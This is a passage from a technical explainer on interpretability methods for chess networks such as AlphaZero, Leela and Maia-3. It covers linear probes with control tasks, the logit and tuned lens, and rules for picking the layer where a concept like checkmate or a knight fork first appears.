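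They also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, taking the positions in the top 0.05 percent after ten blocks. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges of pieces before it evaluates a position, so its formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange. The probe's errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two engines.

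*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes this earlier work as one of the first papers on chess interpretability. Researchers have since moved towards methods that do not need a list of concepts in advance. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3. The transcoder re-expresses the network's feed-forward steps using a large set of learned features. Many of these features corresponded to forks and pins, and they activated most strongly on the squares involved in the tactic. Someone still has to work out what each learned feature means, and a probe remains the more direct tool when the concept is known beforehand.

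### When the probe computes the concept itself

The position of the pieces settles whether a mate threat exists, so the raw input already contains the answer. No layer can add to it. In information theory this is the data processing inequality: if $Z_1$ is the output of one layer and $Z_2$ is computed from it, then $Z_2$ cannot hold more information about the input $X$ than $Z_1$ does,

$$I(X;Z_1) \ge I(X;Z_2).$$

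A layer can make the answer easier to extract, so a probe's score depends on how much computation the probe can do itself. A large neural network trained as a probe could learn the rules for mate and apply them to any layer that still encodes the board. It would score well on every such layer, including the input, and the plot of score by layer would be flat.

Linear probes are popular because they can compute little by themselves. A linear probe can give weight to a rook on an open file and to pawns that hem in the king, but it uses the same weights for every position and cannot store a separate rule for each mating pattern. It still has thousands of activations to work with, so researchers use four kinds of check to estimate how much of the score comes from the probe itself rather than the network.

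A probe trained directly on the raw board input shows what can be predicted before the network does any computation. In AlphaZero, for example, piece counts are fully predictable from the input, so a high score for them in block 5 is not evidence that block 5 computes them.

AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers, fewer than half as many as a block's output, so a probe on a block has more to combine. An untrained network with random weights has as many activations as the trained one and combines its inputs in arbitrary ways, some of which will happen to be useful. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the untrained one at the same layer, training made the difference. McGrath and colleagues' plots include both baselines, with the input along the edge at depth 0 and the untrained network along the edge at training step 0. For many concepts, the score is low along both edges.

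**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn something that the network has no reason to represent. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and with the task of labelling each word in a sentence by its part of speech. For the control, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

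$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. The most common way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly disables parts of it during training, but this did not reliably raise selectivity.

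Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer appears to hold a concept. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but its second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word must keep the same random label each time it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, leaves out this requirement and describes a control task simply as random labels for the inputs. McGrath and colleagues drew an independent random number for each chess position, and probes scored zero at predicting it everywhere. This result was certain in advance, because a new position contains no information about a number drawn at random for it. The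 control would detect test positions that had slipped into the training set, but it cannot show how much a probe can memorise.

A chess control needs a recurring feature, such as the squares of the two kings. A researcher could randomly assign a yes or no to each of the 3,612 legal combinations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, has a second control that shuffles the real labels among examples from the same point in a chain of reasoning. For chess, a researcher could instead shuffle the mate labels among positions with the same pieces left on the board. A probe that beats this control has learned more than which combinations of pieces tend to produce mates.

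*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity as a measure. One probe it tested reached 74.48 percent on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels also depends on how accessible the layer makes the memorised item. By the same logic, an early chess layer might have low selectivity for mate because it represents the kings' squares very clearly, rather than because it lacks information about mate.

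**Description length.** Voita and Titov proposed scoring a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. In one version, the probe trains on a first batch of positions, predicts the next batch, trains on both, and so on. Each prediction costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label:

$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(\text{labels of batch } i+1 \mid \text{activations}\big)$$

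Here $t_1$ is the size of the first of $S$ batches, whose yes-or-no labels take one bit each to encode, and $p_i$ comes from the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. For example, with 10,000 balanced positions, a probe might reach 95 percent accuracy, with well-calibrated probabilities, at each of two layers. Once it reaches that accuracy, each label takes about 0.29 bits. If the probe performs at chance on the first 500 positions at one layer and the first 5,000 at the other, the totals are about 3,200 and 6,400 bits. The concept is much easier to learn from the layer with the smaller total, although the final accuracy is the same at both. McGrath and colleagues suggest this method as a possible improvement on their own.

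### Why scores fall in later layers

A concept that a linear probe can read in one layer may be harder to read in later layers. In the fully trained AlphaZero, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance concepts peak in an early block and then drop sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information and then discard it, or may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

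Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fall in probe accuracy in another network and interpreted it more boldly, as a drift towards "alien" representations in deeper layers. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without external search. Its input is the position in FEN, a text notation, followed by a candidate move. They tested six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, at the layers they number 2, 5, 10 and 15. The probes reached up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but by layer 15 most scores had fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing would score 50.

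Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960. The abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the paper's table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns.

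The small amount of data weakens both conclusions. Each linear probe on a single token has 1,024 weights, which is generally enough to separate any labelling of 240 positions, so success on new positions depends heavily on the penalty. The test scores are also noisy. An accuracy of 60 percent on 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it has a margin of error of about 11 points. For all six concepts, logistic probes trained on Chess960 alone did worse than those trained on standard chess and transferred, as one would expect with so few examples.

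Small samples alone cannot explain why probe performance declines with depth, because every layer had the same data and the decline recurred across concepts and probe types. They could still contribute, because a probe trained on few examples relies on obvious differences, and deeper layers may represent the concept more weakly or less directly.

Probes on the early layers may also have read the category from the chosen move itself. Two of the three methods read the activations at the token used to score that move. If a position belongs to the category "advancement of the f, g and h pawns" and the chosen move pushes the g-pawn, the move reveals the category. That clue would be easiest to read near the input and would fade as the token took on other information, much as word identity did in ELMo. Lomasov and colleagues report no probe on the raw input or an untrained network, so their results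 cannot rule this out.

The paper's third method uses all 79 tokens, and its score also declined. But it applies the same 79 token weights to every activation dimension, so it cannot read one feature from one square and a different feature from another. On standard chess it scored only 57 to 67 percent in the main table, below both other methods. Its decline is therefore weak evidence that the information was no longer in the network.

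Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, show that a linear probe's score can fall while the information remains. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on chess positions. It compressed 768 numbers to 32 and restored them with 99.7 percent accuracy. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen. But the reconstructed board showed the queen more and more reliably, and because it was built only from those 32 numbers, they must still have held that information. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend much better.

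The fall in probe scores in the 270-million-parameter model is therefore more likely to include a change of encoding than the paper suggests. Some loss of information is also plausible, since later layers may no longer use the concept. Distinguishing the two would require thousands of positions per concept, and nonlinear probes with controls at every layer. Without such tests, a low score in a late layer does not show that the network has stopped representing checkmate.

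### Comparing probes with play

To measure how much a concept that a probe can detect matters to play, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's evaluation network six times, each time leaving out positions that contained a particular concept. They then played each retrained version against the regular one in 9,000 games and measured the loss in Elo rating points.

| Concept removed from training | Loss in rating |
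|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes on the regular network had almost the same accuracy for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although losing the first took away about twice as many points as losing the second. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and importance was 0.69. With only six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation rose to 0.83 when accuracy was replaced by the difference in accuracy between the regular and the retrained network, and to 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. However, few researchers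 have the compute to retrain a large network for every concept.

Pálsson and Björnsson wanted to know how much a concept contributes to playing strength. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not improve the correlation, and they conclude that this baseline was not helpful. The baseline can still be used for its original purpose of showing whether training made the concept readable at a given layer. They probed Stockfish's shallow network only after its second layer, so their results don't show how scores change with depth.

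Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, paired probes with tests of play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect two opposite edges. A basic concept is the bridge, in which a player's two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. The study covers nine such patterns in an AlphaZero-style network that plays on a 9 × 9 board.

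For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept and scattered the pattern's pieces in the negative examples. As a control, they moved every cell's contents to a different cell, in the same way on every board, and kept the original labels. The shuffled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex. A linear probe on the raw input does equally well on both versions, since shuffling only changes the order of its weights. By design, then, selectivity is zero at the input, and any gain at a later layer comes from processing that suits real Hex boards.

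The tests of play used 100 boards per concept, on which the network would win if it responded correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did less well with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted a move on such a cell in 25 percent of the tests. The probes' selectivity was also lower for these cells. Play began to improve before the probe scores did, first in moves chosen with Monte Carlo tree search and later in the network's own policy.

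Probes scored highest in the final layers when completing the pattern would win at once, and in the middle layers when the same pattern lay in open space. Lovering and colleagues suggest that recognizing an immediate win requires information from the whole board, or that it feeds directly into the choice of move. They see a similar ordering in AlphaZero's chess plots, where check is represented in later layers than material imbalance.

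A mate in one is the chess counterpart of the immediate win, so this result suggests looking for it late in the network. But the connected patterns in Hex nearly always coincide with a win on the next move, so a probe could learn to detect the imminent win and ignore the pattern. The layer with the highest score may also come well after the layer where the score first rises, so identifying an onset layer from the curve requires a separate rule. Lovering and colleagues also did not test whether failing to represent a pattern on a particular board leads the network to play a wrong move on that board.

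## Reading moves from intermediate layers

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer by passing its activations to the network's own policy head, as if the network ended there. The result is a probability for every legal move. This avoids two problems with probes, which need labelled positions and have scores that depend partly on what the probe itself can compute. The method comes from research on language models, where it turns each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word.

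### The algorithm

For one position and one layer $\ell$, the procedure is:

1. Run the network as usual and store the activations of all 64 squares after layer $\ell$.
2. Skip every later attention and feed-forward step.
3. Bring the stored activations to the scale that the policy head expects.
4. Compute the logits with the policy head, discard the illegal moves and apply the softmax.

Repeating this for the input and every layer gives a series of policies that ends with the network's real output. The method requires no training. It relies on the residual stream, which gives early and late activations at least partly the same format.

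The third step depends on where the network normalises its activations. Most current language models normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward step and leave the residual stream itself alone. The stream is then a plain sum. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds and $L$ is the last layer, the output is

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Head}\Big(\mathrm{LN}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big]\Big).$$

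*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting this sum to zero, which leaves $\mathrm{Head}(\mathrm{LN}[h_\ell])$. One normalisation is enough to prepare the activations for the head.

T82 normalises after each step instead, so every normalisation changes the stream:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

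Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a square's 768 numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned lists of 768 scales and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each number by its own scale. Suppose one number has a scale of 0.9 in every normalisation and another has a scale of 1. After layer 5, nine layers with 18 normalisations remain, which shrink the first number to about 15 percent of its size relative to the second. The policy head was trained on activations that had gone through all 18 normalisations, so if the lens applied only the last one, the head would receive the numbers in the wrong proportions.

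Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the later normalisations and set only the attention and feed-forward outputs to zero. Each layer after $\ell$ becomes

$$h' = \gamma_{\text{att}} \odot \frac{\alpha h - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \gamma_{\text{ff}} \odot \frac{\alpha h' - \mu'}{\sigma'},$$

with the means and standard deviations recomputed for the shortened run. The constant $\alpha$ has no effect here, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The biases $\beta$ are gone because they are fixed contributions from later layers, just like the outputs set to zero. This choice matters little: keeping the biases changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The policy head keeps its own biases, however, and these can still tilt the readings towards some moves.

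As in the final output, each move's logit depends on only two squares. At the input, no square has yet received information from another, so the logit for moving a knight from e5 to f7 can reflect that e5 holds a knight and f7 is empty, but not that Black has a king on h8 and a rook on d8.

### One mate, layer by layer

In one of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Black has a mate in two. The knight on f5 sacrifices itself on g3 with check, White's h-pawn takes it, and the rook on e6 mates on h6 along the file that the pawn has just opened. The lens gives these probabilities, in percent:

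| Read after | Knight to g3 | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 | Top move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7 | 9 | 0 | Queen to f2 (24) |
| Layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Queen takes e5 (23) |
| Layer 5 | 15 | 1 | 0 | Rook takes e5 (24) |
| Layer 6 | 27 | 23 | 3 | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 9 | 19 | 49 | 9 | Queen to g1 |
| Layer 11 | 39 | 22 | 28 | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 12 | 28 | 3 | 52 | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 49 | 2 | 10 | Knight to g3 |
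| Layer 14 (output) | 88 | 0 | 0 | Knight to g3 |

The first six layers rank captures highest. Layers 9 and 10 rank highest a queen check that simply loses the queen. The knight move first ranks highest after layer 6, but it stays on top only from layer 13 onward.

The rook move at layer 12 is harder to interpret. It is the mating move of the solution, played too early. The probabilities don't show whether it ranks highly because of the mate that lies ahead or only because a rook facing the enemy king usually looks promising. Sandmann and colleagues point out that on h6 the rook might pin the h-pawn and threaten the king.

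### Playing strength by layer

To check that the readings are meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues used each one to play chess. They held a tournament among 16 policies, taken from the input, layers 0 to 13 and the full network, with another Leela policy network as a reference. Each pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, and each policy always chose its top move. The 16 policies also played against other programs on Lichess.

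| Read after | Tournament rating | Average gain per layer since the row above | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 258 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 77 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 18 | 1,008 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 35 | 1,072 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 239 | 1,324 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 314 | 1,637 |
| Layer 14 (output) | 2,268 | 598 | 2,237 |

Sandmann and colleagues divide the network into three phases: fast improvement up to layer 5, a plateau until about layer 10, and a steep rise from about layer 11. Layer 11 adds only 35 rating points, so the last phase arguably starts at layer 12, where several of their other measures also change. Layers 12 to 14 account for 60 percent of the total gain. The last layer alone adds 598 points, and a player with that advantage would score about 97 percent under the usual rating formula. That layer's feed-forward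 step also has a far larger output than those of earlier layers.

The solve rate on 10,000 Lichess puzzles also rose faster per layer in the last phase than in the middle phase. The difference was largest for the hardest puzzles, where the solve rate rose up to 24.8 times as fast.

The late gain in strength could mean that the middle layers already rank the moves correctly and the last layers only add confidence. Alternatively, the ranking itself could change. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. They measured confidence by entropy,

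$$H = -\sum_m p(m)\log p(m),$$

which is zero if one move has all the probability and largest if every move has the same. The median entropy hardly changed with depth, so the policies did not generally become more certain.

To compare rankings, they used Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of legal moves and counts the pairs that an intermediate layer and the final output put in the same order ($A$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

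$$\tau = \frac{A-D}{A+D}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 16 legal moves there are 120 pairs, so if the two rankings agree on 90 of them, $\tau$ is 0.5. In T82 the correlation was negative in the early layers, stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. Counting only moves that reached the top five at some layer made almost no difference, so the reordering also affects the serious candidates. The last layers therefore change which moves the network ranks highest, rather than just strengthening an existing preference.

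At every layer, even the earliest, there are positions in which the network's eventual top move already has a probability of 0.6 or more.

These ratings depend on the lens as well as the network. A weak policy after layer 8 might mean that the layer contains little information about which moves are good, or that the information is in a form the policy head cannot use. The tournament shows that the readings contain information about chess, and more of it in deeper layers. Layers 6 to 10 could still contribute substantially to the final move if the policy head can use their results only after later layers have processed them. The tournament also had no player that moved at random, so it does not show how much the reading at the input improves on chance.

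### Knight forks in Maia-3

In three posts from the summer of 2026, Litman describes using the lens to look for a particular tactic. This was Litman's first interpretability experiment, and it used the smallest Maia-3 model, which has 8 layers. The results are therefore preliminary, though the controls make them informative.

For the 500 knight forks described earlier, Litman read the logit of the forking move at 18 points: at the input, after each layer's attention step and after its feed-forward step, and at the final output of the layers. Reading between the two steps can separate their effects, which is useful because only attention moves information between squares.

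For each fork, Litman recorded where the logit first passed +2.5, a somewhat arbitrary threshold. For about 92 percent of the forks, this was immediately after the attention step of layer 5. That is a plausible place for the logit to rise, since a fork depends on the contents of several squares.

A few forks passed the threshold much earlier, some after the attention step of layer 1. In one such position, a pawn, a bishop and a rook all guard the square where the knight lands. Litman suspects that early layers respond to this protection. If so, the logit rose early because the square was protected, not because the move was a fork.

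The second post adds the controls:

| Move | First crossing after the attention step of layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same move, queen removed (check only) | about 70% |
| Same move, king relocated (queen attack only) | 32% |
| Same move, neither king nor queen attacked | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

The low figure for second-best moves suggests that the network does not settle on good moves in general at layer 5. The check accounts for most of the effect. About twice as many check-only moves crossed the threshold at layer 5 as were still the network's first choice, so a move can cross there without being the best on the board. Moves that attacked only the queen first crossed across a wider range of layers, with another 29 percent crossing after the attention step of layer 6.

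Litman also calculated the interaction $I$, the part of the fork's logit that the separate effects of check and queen attack do not explain. It stayed near zero through most of the network and reached about 1.5 at the last layer. Litman concludes that the network mostly adds support for the check to support for the queen attack, without a special response to their combination. This evidence covers only what the policy head can read, and Litman acknowledges that the network could represent the combination earlier in another form.

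The later comparison with pawn forks changed the conclusion. Removing one attention head in layer 5 weakened knight forks but barely affected pawn forks of king and queen. *Fork around and find out part 3* describes the head as an "auditor" of knight moves, supporting those that make real threats and suppressing pointless ones. The peak after layer 5's attention step is therefore better evidence of where strong knight moves, especially checks, gain support than of where the network first represents a fork.

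The layer can also change with the rating setting, even when the network and the board stay the same. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman repeated the lens measurement on the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 with forks by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks, this time recording the point at which a fork's logit passed 75 percent of its final value. That point moved deeper almost steadily for all four pieces as the rating setting rose. This is the reverse of what one might expect, because finding a tactic early leaves more layers to make use of it. Part of the shift may come from the measure itself. If the last layers add more to the logit at high ratings, its final value rises and it reaches 75 percent of that value later, even if nothing changes in the earlier layers.

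### Support for a move and knowledge of a tactic

The lens measures how strongly a layer's activations support a move in the format that the final head reads. A network can represent a tactic many layers before this measure changes.

As a simplified case, suppose the activations at f7 include two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the policy head uses only $u$. If layer 4 records in $v$ that a knight on f7 would attack a king and a rook, the logit of knight to f7 stays the same. If layer 6 then copies this information into $u$, the logit jumps. A probe on f7 could detect the fork two layers before it affects the lens's output for the move.

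The information might also be on the wrong squares for the lens to read, such as h8 and d8, and still need to move to e5 or f7.

A move can also score high for reasons unrelated to the tactic. In another of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, with a knight fork and a discovered attack, the solution is a knight check on d6. At the input, the lens gives this move 32 percent, the second-highest probability on the board. No information has passed between squares yet, so the fork cannot be the reason. The probability drops to 0.05 percent after layer 0 and is still under 2 percent after layer 12, then climbs to 24 percent after layer 13 and 65 percent in the output. To a researcher who looked only for the first high reading, the network would seem to have detected the fork before doing any computation that could reveal it.

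In a third puzzle, the winning move, a queen capture on e8, has a probability of 51 percent after layer 0. Early layers tend to favour captures, so the move may score highly because it is a capture rather than because it wins.

A researcher can narrow down the explanation by using a probe and the lens on the same positions. In the earlier position, for example, Black mates with knight to f2. If a well-controlled probe detects the mate at layer 3 and the move's logit rises at layer 5, the network probably represents the mate before turning it into support for the move. If the logit rises first, the support more likely comes from something else, such as the check. Reading the logit on the version without White's g2 pawn, where the same fork no longer mates, would test this further.

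### The tuned lens

Another weakness of the logit lens is that it replaces the later layers' contributions with zero, although their average may be far from zero. The policy head then receives activations unlike any it received in training. An intermediate layer may also represent the same information in a different format from the final layer, a problem that Belrose and colleagues call representational drift.

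They found that the logit lens failed on several language models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the word the model had just read instead of a plausible next word. The lens also systematically favoured some words over others. At most layers of a version of GPT-Neo, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

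Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The list $b_\ell$ makes up for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's format into that of the final layer. For T82, a translation shared by all 64 squares would have $768^2 + 768 = 590{,}592$ parameters per layer. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the network's final distribution $p$, by minimising the average of

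$$D(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_m p(m)\log\frac{p(m)}{q_\ell(m)}.$$

On language models, the resulting predictions were much less biased and closer to the final output. The lens is trained to match the network's own output rather than correct answers from outside, so training does not reward it for learning facts about the task that the network does not use.

The same target makes the tuned lens less suitable for finding disagreements between layers. Suppose an intermediate layer gives 80 percent to a queen sacrifice that forces mate, while the final output gives it only 10 percent. With all other moves counted as one alternative, the training loss for an accurate reading of that layer would be

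$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15.$$

A tuned lens is trained to match the network's final output. If that output gives a move 10 percent, the loss falls to zero when the lens reports 10 percent for an intermediate layer too. If the activations show that the move gives up a queen, and later layers usually reject such moves, the lens can learn to lower the probability in advance. The intermediate layer would then seem to have already rejected the sacrifice. To avoid this, Sandmann and colleagues chose a lens without training. They wanted to study forgotten puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

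Training does not always hide such disagreements, since a linear translation cannot reproduce everything that later layers do. Belrose and colleagues gave language models prompts that contained incorrectly solved examples. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens's answers at some intermediate layer were more accurate than the model's final output.

The untrained lens can produce the opposite error, showing a disagreement between an intermediate layer and the output that comes only from a difference in format. That explanation becomes much less likely if the tuned lens also ranks the mating move first at an intermediate layer, even though it was trained to match an output that ranks another move higher.

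## Choosing the threshold for the first layer

Probes and the logit lens both give one score per layer. To name the layer where checkmate appears, a researcher also needs a rule for turning those scores into a single number. The simplest rule sets a threshold $\tau$ and takes the first layer whose score $S_\ell$ reaches it:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : S_\ell \ge \tau\}$$

The onset layer is the first layer at which a concept's score passes a threshold. This rule leaves open what to use as the score, how high to set the threshold and whether the score has to stay above it. These choices can affect the onset layer more than the network does. In one of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, worked through below, a mate in two has its onset at layer 0, 8, 10 or 11, or has none, depending on the choices made.

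### A fixed score

Litman's threshold of +2.5 for the logit of a forking move is a simple rule of this kind. The value is somewhat arbitrary, but a bigger problem is that a raw logit has no fixed zero point, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

Training depends on the policy's logits only through the probabilities, so the overall level of the logits can change from one layer's reading to the next. In a position with two legal moves, the logits might be 2.6 and 4.0 at one layer, and the first move would pass the threshold even though its probability is only 20 percent. At another layer the logits might be 2.0 and 0, and the same move would fail to pass even though its probability is 88 percent.

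A move's probability also depends on the number of legal moves. If one move has a logit of 2.5 and all the others have 0, its probability is 71 percent when there are five others and 30 percent when there are 29.

The log-odds of a move avoid both problems:

$$\ln\frac{p(m)}{1-p(m)} = z_m - \ln\sum_{m'\neq m} e^{z_{m'}}$$

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the log-odds, which take every competing move into account. In the two-move example, the log-odds are −1.4 and +2, which puts the two layers in the right order. A log-odds threshold of 0 is also easy to interpret, because it corresponds to a probability of 50 percent.

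Litman's main result probably holds despite this objection. Few of the second-best moves on the same boards first crossed the threshold after the attention step of layer 5, but they would have risen with the forks if all logits had risen together there. A rerun with log-odds and several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the threshold of 2.5.

Probe scores have a fixed scale, which makes a fixed threshold easier to defend, but a probe can pass it for the wrong reason. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) probed five language models to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a follow-up analysis, they defined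 the onset as the first depth at which the score reached 0.65 and stayed at or above that level at the next depth tested.

For factual questions, nine of the 11 combinations of model and question set had an onset at 5 percent of the network's depth, in layer 1 or 2. But in nine of the 11, the probe at the onset layer did no better than a simple classifier given only the words of the question, so the early onsets aren't evidence that the network had computed anything by that depth.

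### A margin over a control

Subtracting a control curve $C_\ell$ deals with this directly:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : S_\ell - C_\ell \ge \delta\}$$

The control could be a probe on the raw board, a probe on the same layer of an untrained network, or the score for a matched position, such as a check that is almost checkmate. The rule then measures what the layer adds to the information already available.

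The margin rule combines the noise of two curves, and the size of the margin depends on the control. If a probe on the raw board already has a balanced accuracy of 92 percent, no layer can beat it by 10 points, so the rule gives no onset however well the network represents the concept. A strict control can also hide a real change. Suppose the scores for mates and near-mates rise together at layer 4 and separate at layer 7. The rule gives layer 7, which is right for "mate" but misses that something relevant to mate became readable at layer 4.

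### A fraction of the maximum

A sensitive threshold can put the onset at the first layer. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed the 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures, for the parts of a protein that line a pocket where another molecule can bind. They sorted the proteins into four groups by their similarity to proteins available before the network's training cutoff. The probe beat their noise threshold at every block in all four groups, so the onset was always the first block and could not distinguish the groups.

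They had already specified a second measure, the first layer with 90 percent of the gain over layer 0:

$$\ell_{90} = \min\Big\{\ell : S_\ell \ge S_0 + 0.9\,\big(\max_{k} S_k - S_0\big)\Big\}$$

Chess probes may well need something similar, because a simple cue such as a queen near the enemy king can raise the score for checkmate above chance at the first layer.

A drawback of $\ell_{90}$ is that it does not reflect the height of the curve. A concept whose balanced accuracy rises from 50 to 55 percent can have the same $\ell_{90}$ as one that rises from 50 to 95 percent. Because the maximum is taken over many noisy scores, it also tends to be too high and may occur at a layer that scored well by chance.

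Subtracting the starting value is essential when the score is a logit. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* sets its threshold at 75 percent of the fork's final logit. If a logit takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 over four layers, it reaches that threshold at the third. Adding 12 to every move's logit at every layer would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but the values would become 12, 13, 15 and 16, and the logit would reach the threshold at the first layer. The paper's finding that forks appear deeper at higher rating settings would be better supported if it also held for the gain in log-odds.

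### The steepest rise and the expected layer

Another approach uses no threshold and selects the layer with the largest increase, $S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$. This is a reasonable way to find the layer that contributes most, and a good guide to where to intervene, but that layer may not be the first where the concept is readable. For example, if a fork becomes readable at layer 3 and the last layer greatly amplifies every strong move, this rule selects the last layer.

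The result also depends on whether the rise is measured in probability or log-odds. If a move's probability jumps from 0.1 to 2 percent and later from 50 to 70 percent, its log-odds rise by 3.0 in the first jump and only 0.85 in the second. The earlier jump is therefore the steepest in log-odds, even though the later one is the steepest in probability.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used all the increases instead of the largest. They studied BERT, a language model, and wanted to know at which depth it works out properties such as a word's part of speech or its role in the sentence. A probe on a single layer did not seem sufficient to them, because the information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. They therefore trained a series of probes, each with access to the input and to every layer up to a certain depth.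 With $S_{\le\ell}$ for the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to $\ell$, and $S_{\le -1}$ for the score from the input alone, the expected layer is

$$\bar\ell = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\,\big(S_{\le\ell}-S_{\le\ell-1}\big)}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\big(S_{\le\ell}-S_{\le\ell-1}\big)},$$

where $L$ is the last layer. (Tenney and colleagues number the input 0, so their values are one higher.) If the input alone gives a score of 0.50 and four successive layers bring it to 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, the expected layer is

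$$\frac{0\times 0.1 + 1\times 0.2 + 2\times 0.1 + 3\times 0}{0.4} = 1.$$

The formula uses the whole curve, so one noisy score has limited influence. But the result is an average, so it can be a layer where the score doesn't rise. For example, a score that rises only at layers 0 and 2, by 0.2 each time, has an expected layer of 1.

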